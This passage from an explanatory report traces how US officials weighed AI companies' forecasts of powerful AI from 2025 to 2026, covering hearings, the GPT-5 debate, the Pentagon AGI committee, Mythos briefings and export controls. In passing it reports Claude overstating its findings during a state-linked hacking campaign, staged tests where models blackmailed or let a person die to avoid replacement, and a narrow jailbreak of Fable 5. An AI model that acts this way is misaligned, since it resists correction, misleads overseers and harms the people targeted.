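Anthropic's last testimony of the year did not repeat those dates. Tarun Chhabra, who led the company's national security work and had been a technology adviser on Biden's National Security Council, testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". He did not define powerful AI, and elsewhere in the statement he expected its capabilities "in the next few years".

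Chhabra's main prediction repeated a sentence from Anthropic's March submission word for word. Anthropic therefore still stood by the claim, but it may not have made a new estimate of the date. The deadline was almost four years away in March and a little over three years away in December. Anthropic left it unchanged, which suggests that nothing in those nine months had seriously disappointed the company.

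His evidence was an attack that Anthropic had discovered in September. Chhabra called it "a harbinger, not an anomaly". Hackers who the company believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in only for strategic decisions.

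Working alone through a long, complex task is one of the four properties in Anthropic's March definition, so the attack was evidence of progress towards powerful AI. But it was less impressive than Chhabra made it sound. Chhabra did not tell the senators that Anthropic had said, in its own report on the attack, that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

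He also offered some evidence of sincerity. In September, Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based, which cost it revenue. A company that expected powerful AI soon would have good reason to do this. But Anthropic also wanted American government customers, and the ban probably helped to reassure them. Clark had told the House that all 18 US intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's models.

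### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI changed their minds

The table compares the main forecasts with those that Anthropic made in March.

| Statement | Capability | Date | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Powerful AI, with four properties | "As soon as late 2026 or 2027" | "Could emerge" |
| Anthropic, March | "Powerful AI technology" | By January 2029 | "Will be built" |
| Altman, 8 May | AGI, at human level in many fields | By January 2029 | "Confident" |
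| Clark, 25 June, in writing | Powerful AI, a "major advancement" | By late 2026 or early 2027 | "Could be buildable" |
| Clark, 25 June, to LaHood | "Truly transformative technology" | End of 2026 | "Expect" |
| Clark, 25 June, to Khanna | Powerful AI | End of 2026 or early 2027 | "Arrives" |
| Clark, 10 September | "Very powerful AI systems" | 2026 or 2027 | "Expect" |
| Chhabra, 2 December | "Powerful AI technology" | By January 2029 | "Will be built" |
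| Park, 18 December | Help with experiments and faster research | 2026 | "Believe" models "will be able to" |

Anthropic could have made most of these statements without changing its mind. Suppose it always put the chance of powerful AI at 30 per cent by the end of 2026, 45 per cent by the end of March 2027, 70 per cent by the end of 2027 and 95 per cent by January 2029. It could then honestly say that powerful AI "could" be buildable by early 2027, that it "expected" such systems in 2026 or 2027, and, with slight exaggeration, that they "will" exist by the end of Trump's term.

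Clark's answers to LaHood and Khanna do not fit these numbers, because they made arrival by early 2027 sound more likely than not. Either his prepared statement understated Anthropic's confidence or his spoken answers overstated it. The written statements are probably the better guide to the company's opinion, since witnesses have time to check them, but the members at the hearing heard the bolder version several times.

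OpenAI's record contains too little for such a comparison. Altman gave the Senate one dated forecast of AGI, and his colleagues neither repeated nor withdrew it in their two letters.

### What Google told American and British officials

The official record from 2023 to 2025 appears to contain no dated forecast of AGI from any executive of Google or Google DeepMind. Hassabis had chances to give one. In May 2023 he, Altman and Amodei met Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in Downing Street. The joint statement afterwards mentioned dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", but gave no dates for them. Hassabis also attended Sunak's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

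In Washington, neither the Senate's private forum in September 2023, which Pichai attended, nor Google's March 2025 submission produced a public date for the arrival of powerful AI. Executives may have given officials dates in private, but no public account confirms it.

Hassabis was much less reserved when speaking outside government. In May 2023 he said at a conference that AGI could be a few years away, "maybe within a decade". On 17 March 2025, four days after Google filed its submission, he told reporters in London that he expected AGI to begin to emerge in five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But earlier that year he had said AGI was "probably three to five years away" (2028 to 2030). He may have had a different stage of development in mind each time, and his definition of AGI was more demanding than Altman's.

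CSET's witness quoted one of these estimates, three to five years, to a House Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Altman's forecast and Amodei's view that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Google had not submitted the estimate itself and did not have to answer questions about it.

Google's silence made the companies seem to agree more than they did. A member of Congress who relied on their testimony would have heard only from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both expected their milestones by January 2029. The member would not have learned that the head of Google DeepMind thought AGI might take until 2035.

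## How officials judged the forecasts in 2025

According to the official transcript, no member of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party told Clark in June 2025 that they believed his dates or disputed them. After hearing Clark's nearest date, LaHood thanked him and yielded the floor. Khanna heard a similar date and turned to graduate unemployment. Only Moulton used the timeline in an argument. After Clark stressed how little time there was to act, Moulton said he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes that week on a ban on state AI laws.

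### Serious about AGI, silent about the date

The members were interested in AGI, though. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army, which he described as a form of AGI. He was drafting an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. He didn't say when the country would need such a law, and he could reasonably have wanted one even if he thought AGI was 20 years away.

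Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, took up Beall's warning that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. She asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of an advanced system, leaving the world to deal with an independent AI. She ran out of time and asked for written answers. Tokuda also said that today's unreliable models were probably the simplest that people would ever have to manage, which implies that she expected AI to improve, but not necessarily quickly.

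Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to accepting a short timeline. He said he understood that AI systems would "soon" be able to conduct their own research and development, and he asked the witnesses where the red line was. Beall put it at the point where a system could build its own successors, and Moran "absolutely" agreed. Automated research is one of the main reasons people expect powerful AI early, but nobody asked Moran whether "soon" meant two years or ten.

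Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, worried more about an experiment than about any forecast. Anthropic had put Claude in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace it, and in some runs Claude tried to blackmail the executive. When Dunn asked whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

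Other members reacted to the frightening examples. Krishnamoorthi brought up a test in which a model let a fictional human die rather than be replaced, and Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Nobody asked about the results in Clark's written testimony on how quickly Claude was getting better at speeding up AI training, though these were far better evidence about the pace of progress. A model that blackmails someone in a staged test may be dangerous, but the test doesn't help predict whether powerful AI will arrive in 2027 or 2037.

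Some observers nonetheless thought the hearing was a turning point. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called it the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* was similarly positive, but its author admitted that this might be wishful thinking and pointed out that Congress still seemed ready to bar states from regulating AI for a decade.

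Votes on the proposed ban are better evidence of what officials believed than the questions were. The House had already passed, by a single vote, a version of the budget bill that contained the ban. If Clark was right, the ban would have left states unable to respond to powerful AI for roughly the first eight years after it arrived, with no federal law in place of theirs. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, though senators could have voted that way without expecting AGI. Moulton had based his argument mainly on social media, which he said Congress had neglected for 20 years, and other opponents wanted states to keep their powers.

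### Sacks and Krishnan declare the forecasts wrong

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, was much more willing to judge. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X on 9 August, in a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted. He was thinking of predictions of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors far behind and quickly becomes superintelligent. Sacks gave three observations against this:

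- the leading models were scoring about the same on standard tests;
- companies kept overtaking one another with each new release;
- models were specialising in areas such as coding and maths, so no single one was becoming best at everything.

These are good reasons to think that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but they are weak evidence about 2027. The models would probably look just as evenly matched two years before a take-off as they would if none were coming. The blogger Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, compared this kind of reasoning to concluding in 1911 that a 1906 warning about the rising likelihood of a great-power war was mistaken because no war had come.

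The companies' forecasts also didn't require a take-off by one company. If five American developers all built powerful AI within a few months of each other and by Anthropic's date, the forecast would be right and Sacks's observations would still hold. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) described the main message of Sacks's post as being that one dominant model now looked far-fetched, which doesn't address when AI will match Nobel Prize winners.

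Sacks's more relevant claim, further down, was that models could not set their own goals, and that people had to prompt them heavily, check their output and repeat the process before a business got much value. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI requires a model to work alone for hours, days or weeks, so a model that needs this much supervision falls well short. Sacks gave no figures for how fast the need for supervision was shrinking, which an official would still want to know.

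He called AGI "overhyped", though he acknowledged that the situation "could change". He did not mention Anthropic's or Altman's dates. Fortune (2025) placed him between Amodei and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who had reportedly attended OpenAI's briefing in January, hedged less. In a post that Zvi quoted, he called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The post doesn't define "imminent", but a forecast of AGI by January 2029 could not yet be proven wrong in the summer of 2025. Zvi thought the claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but plainly wrong for the longer periods that matter to policy.

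Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, neither accepted nor attacked the forecasts. His opening statement to a Senate subcommittee on 10 September contains no date for AGI (transcript in Hendrix 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). Kratsios said the administration was approaching AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness".

A month later an interviewer from Statecraft, a newsletter about government, asked Kratsios what he would say to people who were more worried about where AI was heading. He talked about the race with China and the benefits of American technology. He thought AI would probably be the greatest "unlock" for science in history. The only short deadline he gave concerned exports. He said that for the next year or two the United States could be the only powerful supplier of chips, models and applications together.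 He didn't mention AGI, but his silence isn't good evidence of disbelief, because there were limits on the topics he could discuss.

### GPT-5 and the supposed slowdown

Sacks had posted two days after OpenAI's poorly received launch of GPT-5. Many people had expected the new model to be as big an advance as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3, but it improved less than that on the models OpenAI already sold. Critics quickly found simple questions that it got wrong, and many users asked for the old model back.

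Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *The New York Times* that, after GPT-5, governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that Altman now considered "AGI" an unhelpful term, though he had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. He had not necessarily backed away from the date he had given the Senate in May.

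Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published that August, predicted that policymakers in Washington would accept the story that AI progress was slowing and would see preparing for transformative AI as less urgent. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, published the same month, warned that decision-makers would get the false impression that there had been little progress towards AGI.

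Even then, good evidence suggested that progress had not slowed. Epoch AI, a research group that Zvi cited, found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did far better on standard tests than the generation before. OpenAI had released few important models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so customers noticed the whole improvement at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, among others, and its competitors released many more. Someone who compared GPT-5 with o3, released four months earlier, could easily mistake four months of progress for a whole generation's.

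GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger models still brought larger gains. Zvi argued that OpenAI had designed it to be economical to run, and that it was almost certainly smaller than the earlier GPT-4.5. CSET thought OpenAI was aiming for ease of use and wide adoption, much as it had with ChatGPT in 2022. Transformer added that bigger models were on the way. It also cited the time-horizon graph from the evaluator METR, which showed that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take humans, was still growing rapidly.

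The most striking evidence came from mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked two groups in 2022 how likely this was by 2025. One group consisted of experts in the field and the other of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. It had also asked them about scores on three standard tests by June 2025. Zvi reported the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

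| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' 2.3 per cent forecast scores 0.95 on the squared-error scale, where 1 is the worst possible score. An official might have thought them the safest people to trust because they had no models to sell, but they underestimated AI progress in all four cases. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, however, so they were not independent surprises. Olympiad problems also have clear answers and take hours at most, unlike the work of running a laboratory.

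The companies had made errors in the opposite direction, by predicting change too soon. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Zvi estimated that the true figure in September was about 40 per cent of all code, and 20 to 25 per cent of the code that companies put to use. A reader objected that Amodei might have meant only code at Anthropic, which would make the forecast ambiguous and perhaps not wrong. Zvi still thought that officials and others should put less weight on Anthropic's projections, mainly those about how fast people would adopt AI. This was a better argument against the company than any in Sacks's August post, which didn't mention it.

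Anthropic did not change its date in response to GPT-5 or to this miss. On 31 August, Clark wrote that powerful AI was "pretty well on track" to be buildable at the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027, though there were many reasons it might not happen. He was using the definition in Amodei's essay, which is a tougher standard than the "major advancement" he had described to the House. Zvi, who thought the White House was badly wrong about AGI, said he would be very surprised if Clark's date proved right. Marcus told a questioner that he might agree on 8 to 15 years. So an official could reject Anthropic's date and still have good reason to prepare for AGI in the 2030s.

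### The charge of fear-mongering

Sacks next attacked Anthropic's motives. In an October essay, Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and, according to Lee (2025) in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, described himself as "deeply afraid" of its trajectory. Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

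The second claim is hard to believe as stated. Lehane had counted 781 AI-related bills in the states by March, far too many to plausibly be the work of one company. The first claim was a version of the general argument about commercial interest, but Sacks applied it only to Anthropic, even though Altman had given the Senate a similar timeline and OpenAI had asked Washington for tax credits and guarantees. OpenAI, like Sacks, opposed the state laws.

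Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. He also listed many points of agreement with the administration, and repeated that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

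Amodei's answer is strong on startups but weaker on regulatory capture, because a law that spares small companies may still burden some large rivals more than Anthropic. He hardly answered the charge of fear-mongering. The best defence would have been evidence that the fears were justified, but his statement contains no date for powerful AI and no measurements of progress. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) accordingly presented the statement as a call for a national standard and for cooperation with Trump. Amodei may have judged that repeating the forecast would only prolong the quarrel.

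Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from years of covering technology companies that Clark and Amodei were sincere. If so, the charge that their forecast was a commercial tactic fails, but the forecast could still be wrong.

By November Sacks was offering another explanation, based more on ideology than profit. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it was turning the public against AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, had touched on a similar idea at the June hearing. When she asked Clark about conflicts of interest, she mentioned his colleagues' past roles at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration, but not Anthropic's sales. An official who accepts either explanation can set a forecast aside without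 examining the evidence for it.

### What the government did

The administration kept buying from Anthropic while criticising it. In July the Defense Department had awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security, and federal agencies could get Claude for $1. These deals show that officials found the existing models useful, or at least promising, but the deals would have made sense even if officials did not expect AGI.

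Congress went further in the annual defence bill. On 31 July 2025, a senator introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025). The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead it, and its members would include the vice chiefs of the armed services, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*. In December, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a compromise defence bill that contained the same proposal, with the committee renamed the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The defence bill became law on 18 December.

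The title no longer mentioned AGI, but the committee's duties still covered it. ARI, an advocacy group that welcomed the measure, reported in *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* that the committee must analyse how and when AGI might develop and assess how close America's adversaries are to it. The committee must also write Pentagon policy for evaluating and governing such systems, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. The Pentagon would now have to form its own view of when AGI might arrive, a question Anthropic had been answering for it.

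The committee's schedule suggests that Congress thought AGI worth planning for but did not accept the companies' nearest dates. According to ETO's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. That report would come too late if powerful AI arrived in late 2026, but it would give the Pentagon a tight but useful two years to act on the findings if AGI arrived in January 2029.

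Even this is limited evidence of what legislators believed. The defence bill is one of the few that Congress must pass each year, and this one had nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption. A member who voted for it may never have read the section on AGI. The senators and staff who wrote that section and kept it in the final text probably took the possibility of AGI seriously, and the committee was an easy precaution for anyone unsure.

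### The grounds officials gave, and what they kept private

Officials relied on different grounds, and some of the most useful ones barely came up in public.

| Ground | Who used it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial motive | Sacks, in October | A company might make the forecast even if it were false |
| Past errors | Sacks and Krishnan | Some predictions of rapid change had not come true so far |
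| Vague terms | Neither Sacks nor Krishnan, whose "imminent" was also vague | Two people may be arguing about different events |
| Measured trends | No member at the June hearing | How fast models are improving |
| Firsthand use | Krishnamoorthi, who tried Claude before questioning Clark | What models can do now |

Krishnamoorthi had asked Claude to describe the committee's chairman and thought the answer accurate. His staff had also asked Claude and DeepSeek's model to promote eating disorders, and only Claude refused. Tests like these are a sensible way to learn about a product's safeguards, but they can mislead about the future of AI, since a user may read too much into one good answer or one silly mistake. Krishnan had seen OpenAI's technology up close in January and still decided by that summer that predictions of imminent AGI were wrong.

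What each official said publicly about the forecasts also matched the policies they favoured. Moulton, who wanted states to remain free to regulate, welcomed the short timeline, while Sacks, who wanted less regulation, dismissed the predictions of take-off. They may have sincerely held these beliefs and based their policies on them, or picked the forecasts that suited their policies. Their statements in 2025 don't show which explanation is right, and the change of mood in Washington after the new models of 2026 doesn't show what anyone had privately thought before.

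Much of the contact between companies and officials left no detailed public record. Krishnamoorthi mentioned a previous meeting in which Clark had described entering his diary into Claude. Dunn, who had read Clark's newsletter, greeted him as someone he already knew. When Moran asked about electricity, Clark offered to continue in a private conversation. Transformer reported that, according to newly released documents, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis within a few months. There is no public account of whether he asked them when powerful AI would arrive, or which of them he believed.

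## Demonstrations and government review of new models, April to August 2026

In 2025 officials had been arguing about systems that did not exist yet, but in spring 2026 Anthropic showed them Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public. Several agencies were soon trying it themselves.

Officials who agreed with Anthropic in April 2026 were probably not doing so for convenience, because the Trump administration was hostile to the company. Boak and O'Brien (2026) report in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Anthropic had wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. In February Trump posted that his administration "will not do business with them again!" Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, tried to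 declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, an unprecedented move against an American company. A federal judge blocked enforcement of Trump's directive in March. The White House was also still firmly against regulation, and on 20 March it published a legislative framework that would largely give AI companies free rein, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026).

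### What Anthropic could show

The earliest evidence of the briefings is weak. NCT (2026), an obscure news site, relayed an Axios report of 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" in 2026. An accidental leak had revealed the model's existence three days earlier. The warning had the usual weaknesses of a company forecast, since it specified a year but gave no probability and did not define "large-scale".

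Anthropic's public announcement on 7 April was much easier to check. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company described flaws that the model had found in three widely used pieces of software:

- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- FFmpeg, which handles video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.
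- The Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, had several flaws that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

The maintainers had already patched all of these, so outsiders could compare the old code with the new. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can practically reconstruct a document from its hash, but changing even one letter of the document produces a different hash. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same details on 7 April. This let Anthropic keep dangerous details secret while committing to a claim that others could later test, which Amodei had not done with his biological study in 2023.

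The evidence had gaps. Anthropic chose the examples, and the total of "thousands" of serious flaws was its own count. The announcement did not give the number of false alarms, which matters to anyone who has to check the reported flaws. By June, about 50 partner organisations had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

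Britain's AI Security Institute did the best outside check of Mythos Preview. It called the model a "step up" over earlier ones and found that it could exploit systems with a "weak security posture". This finding is more modest than Anthropic's statement that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at such work. It was still enough to worry a government, because many important systems are weakly defended.

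### Who heard about the model, and who could use it

Before the launch, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on how the model could help both attackers and defenders, the company confirmed in The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026). According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), the briefings included NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and helps protect banks and power plants.

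Semafor reported that the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve urgently summoned Wall Street leaders, and that the Treasury sought access to the model to look for vulnerabilities. On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

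JD Vance, the vice-president, was also briefed at the White House, which added to his alarm. He then told Altman, Amodei, Pichai and other chief executives on a call that models like Mythos threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments could not defend. This account comes from SarkariForms' *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report from May. Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, joined the call, as did Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the White House chose to lead its response. Officials then asked Anthropic not to widen access to the model for now.

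An agency could be briefed on a model without being able to test it. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access to the model, though some other agencies were already using it. CISA's staff therefore had to rely on what Anthropic and colleagues at other agencies told them. In mid-June CISA was still only about to get access, according to reporting cited by Defense One (2026).

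Anthropic continued briefing officials in May. On May 7 and 8 it hosted chief information officers from federal agencies for sessions focused on defending their systems against attacks that used advanced AI, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). In mid-May its executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee on how well Mythos detected software vulnerabilities.

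The agencies' actions are better evidence of belief than the meetings. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the White House had at one point considered an order to remove Anthropic from government systems, but that agencies began testing Mythos anyway. In late April a source told Axios that White House officials were looking for a way to "save face and bring em back in" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Officials would have had little reason to repair an embarrassing feud if the first tests had shown the model to be ordinary. The decision to test it is weaker evidence, because sceptics who distrusted Anthropic would also have wanted to test the model.

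### Ball's account of a change of mind

Ball, the former White House adviser who drafted most of the AI Action Plan, made the clearest claim that officials had changed their view of AI progress. On 13 April he told The Hill that "a bunch of people" in the administration were "coming to the realization" that AI had not plateaued, although some officials had predicted the summer before that it would. The reporter paraphrased his remarks about a plateau but quoted him as saying that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this".

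Ball named no officials and had left the government, so his account of what officials believed was second-hand. He was also not neutral, since he had expected such models himself and later joined OpenAI. Still, his account fits what officials did that month better than the view that they had expected such a model. If they had, they would presumably have made sure that the government's main civilian cyber defence agency could use Mythos.

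Someone could have concluded from Mythos that AI was still improving quickly, rather than reaching a plateau, without accepting Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in late 2026 or 2027. If they had moved their own estimate from 2045 to 2035, that would have been a big change, but they would still have thought Anthropic's forecast was far too early.

### Officials and experts who thought the alarm overdone

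Boak and O'Brien reported that some industry experts wondered whether Anthropic was calling its model too dangerous to release as a marketing ploy. The suspicion was reasonable, because the announcement brought the company enormous attention and Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once $100 million in free credits ran out. But a ploy would not explain the patched flaws or the British test.

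Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier, said on his podcast, *All-In*, that people always had to ask whether a warning from the company was part of a "Chicken Little routine". But he gave Anthropic credit on hacking and called this warning "more on the real side". He reasoned that a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding bugs, some of which are security flaws, and then at combining those flaws into an attack. His concession is more convincing than an ally's praise would be, because he had a strong incentive to call Mythos another false alarm. He also based it on how the ability arises, so it didn't depend on his trusting Anthropic.

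By May he was trying to calm people down. He said he did not think Mythos was an "existential threat" as long as everyone used the new tools to strengthen their defences. A powerful hacking model can still leave everyone safer in the end if defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. His argument is weakest on that condition, because rural hospitals and small water companies, the places that worried Vance, often can't patch quickly.

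The Wall Street Journal reported that other officials and congressional aides feared the White House was overreacting and abandoning its own policy. They objected mainly to new regulation, and someone could do so without doubting that Mythos worked.

In the same week as the Wiles meeting, Clark played down Mythos in a different way, telling a Semafor conference that it was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar systems "in a few months". He expected Chinese models with downloadable weights to follow a year to a year and a half after that. The first part of this forecast came true within about a month, when OpenAI previewed a cyber model with similar abilities. Officials could check that part almost at once, unlike Clark's date for powerful AI. The forecast also gave them a practical reason to write general rules instead of making a deal with one company.

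### The executive order of 2 June

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested in early May that the government might review advanced models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines. Critics allied with the administration objected loudly. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy government intervention, said this would "upend" Trump's policy of promoting growth. Trump then postponed a signing ceremony for an executive order because he worried it might weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a revised order less than two weeks later.

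Tech Policy Press explained that the revision cut the maximum period of early government access from 90 days to 30. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, called this a "minor win" for the industry and thought the order was otherwise much the same as earlier drafts.

The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process that would work as follows:

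1. Agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
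5. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval in advance.

The 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Many of Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it on 7 April. Had the new process been in place, officials could have started testing the model in about February, before anything leaked.

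The order is weak evidence that the administration accepted any forecast of AGI. Like the AI Action Plan, it does not mention AGI or put a date on any level of ability. Its threshold depends only on hacking ability, so it might cover a narrow hacking tool but would not cover a model that could do a Nobel Prize winner's work in chemistry and was mediocre at hacking. Trump could sign it without believing any forecast about 2027. But he set up a permanent process for models that did not exist yet, which makes sense only if more models like Mythos were coming. Clark had forecast more such models in the next few months, and the administration was evidently prepared to act on that forecast.

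The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the voluntary process would miss models whose developers declined to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. According to King & Spalding, a law firm, the White House said in a social media post that overseeing AI models would be "government overreach" and that it was not doing so.

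### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, its newest public model, and Mythos 5, a related model for vetted users. The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner within the country as a "deemed" export. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

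Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, triggered the crackdown.

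Anthropic based its defence on the difference between universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, and narrow ones, which get past the safeguards only for particular requests. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

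Anthropic had alarmed Washington in April, but in June it urged calm, when it was losing customers every day the alarm lasted. An official who discounted the April warning because Anthropic profited from it should have discounted the June reassurance for the same reason. Both claims could be tested. If GPT-5.5 found the same flaws when given the same code, removing Fable 5 would have done little to stop attackers from finding them. The government has not published such a comparison.

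Officials may have accepted Anthropic's warnings about Mythos and concluded that even a small weakness in a related model's safeguards was unacceptable, or they may have been more concerned about the company than the model. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* took the second view, and suspected that officials were "not that seriously spooked". Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the directive a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. He noted that Amodei had argued that same month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, but only after outside assessment and with protection against arbitrary decisions.

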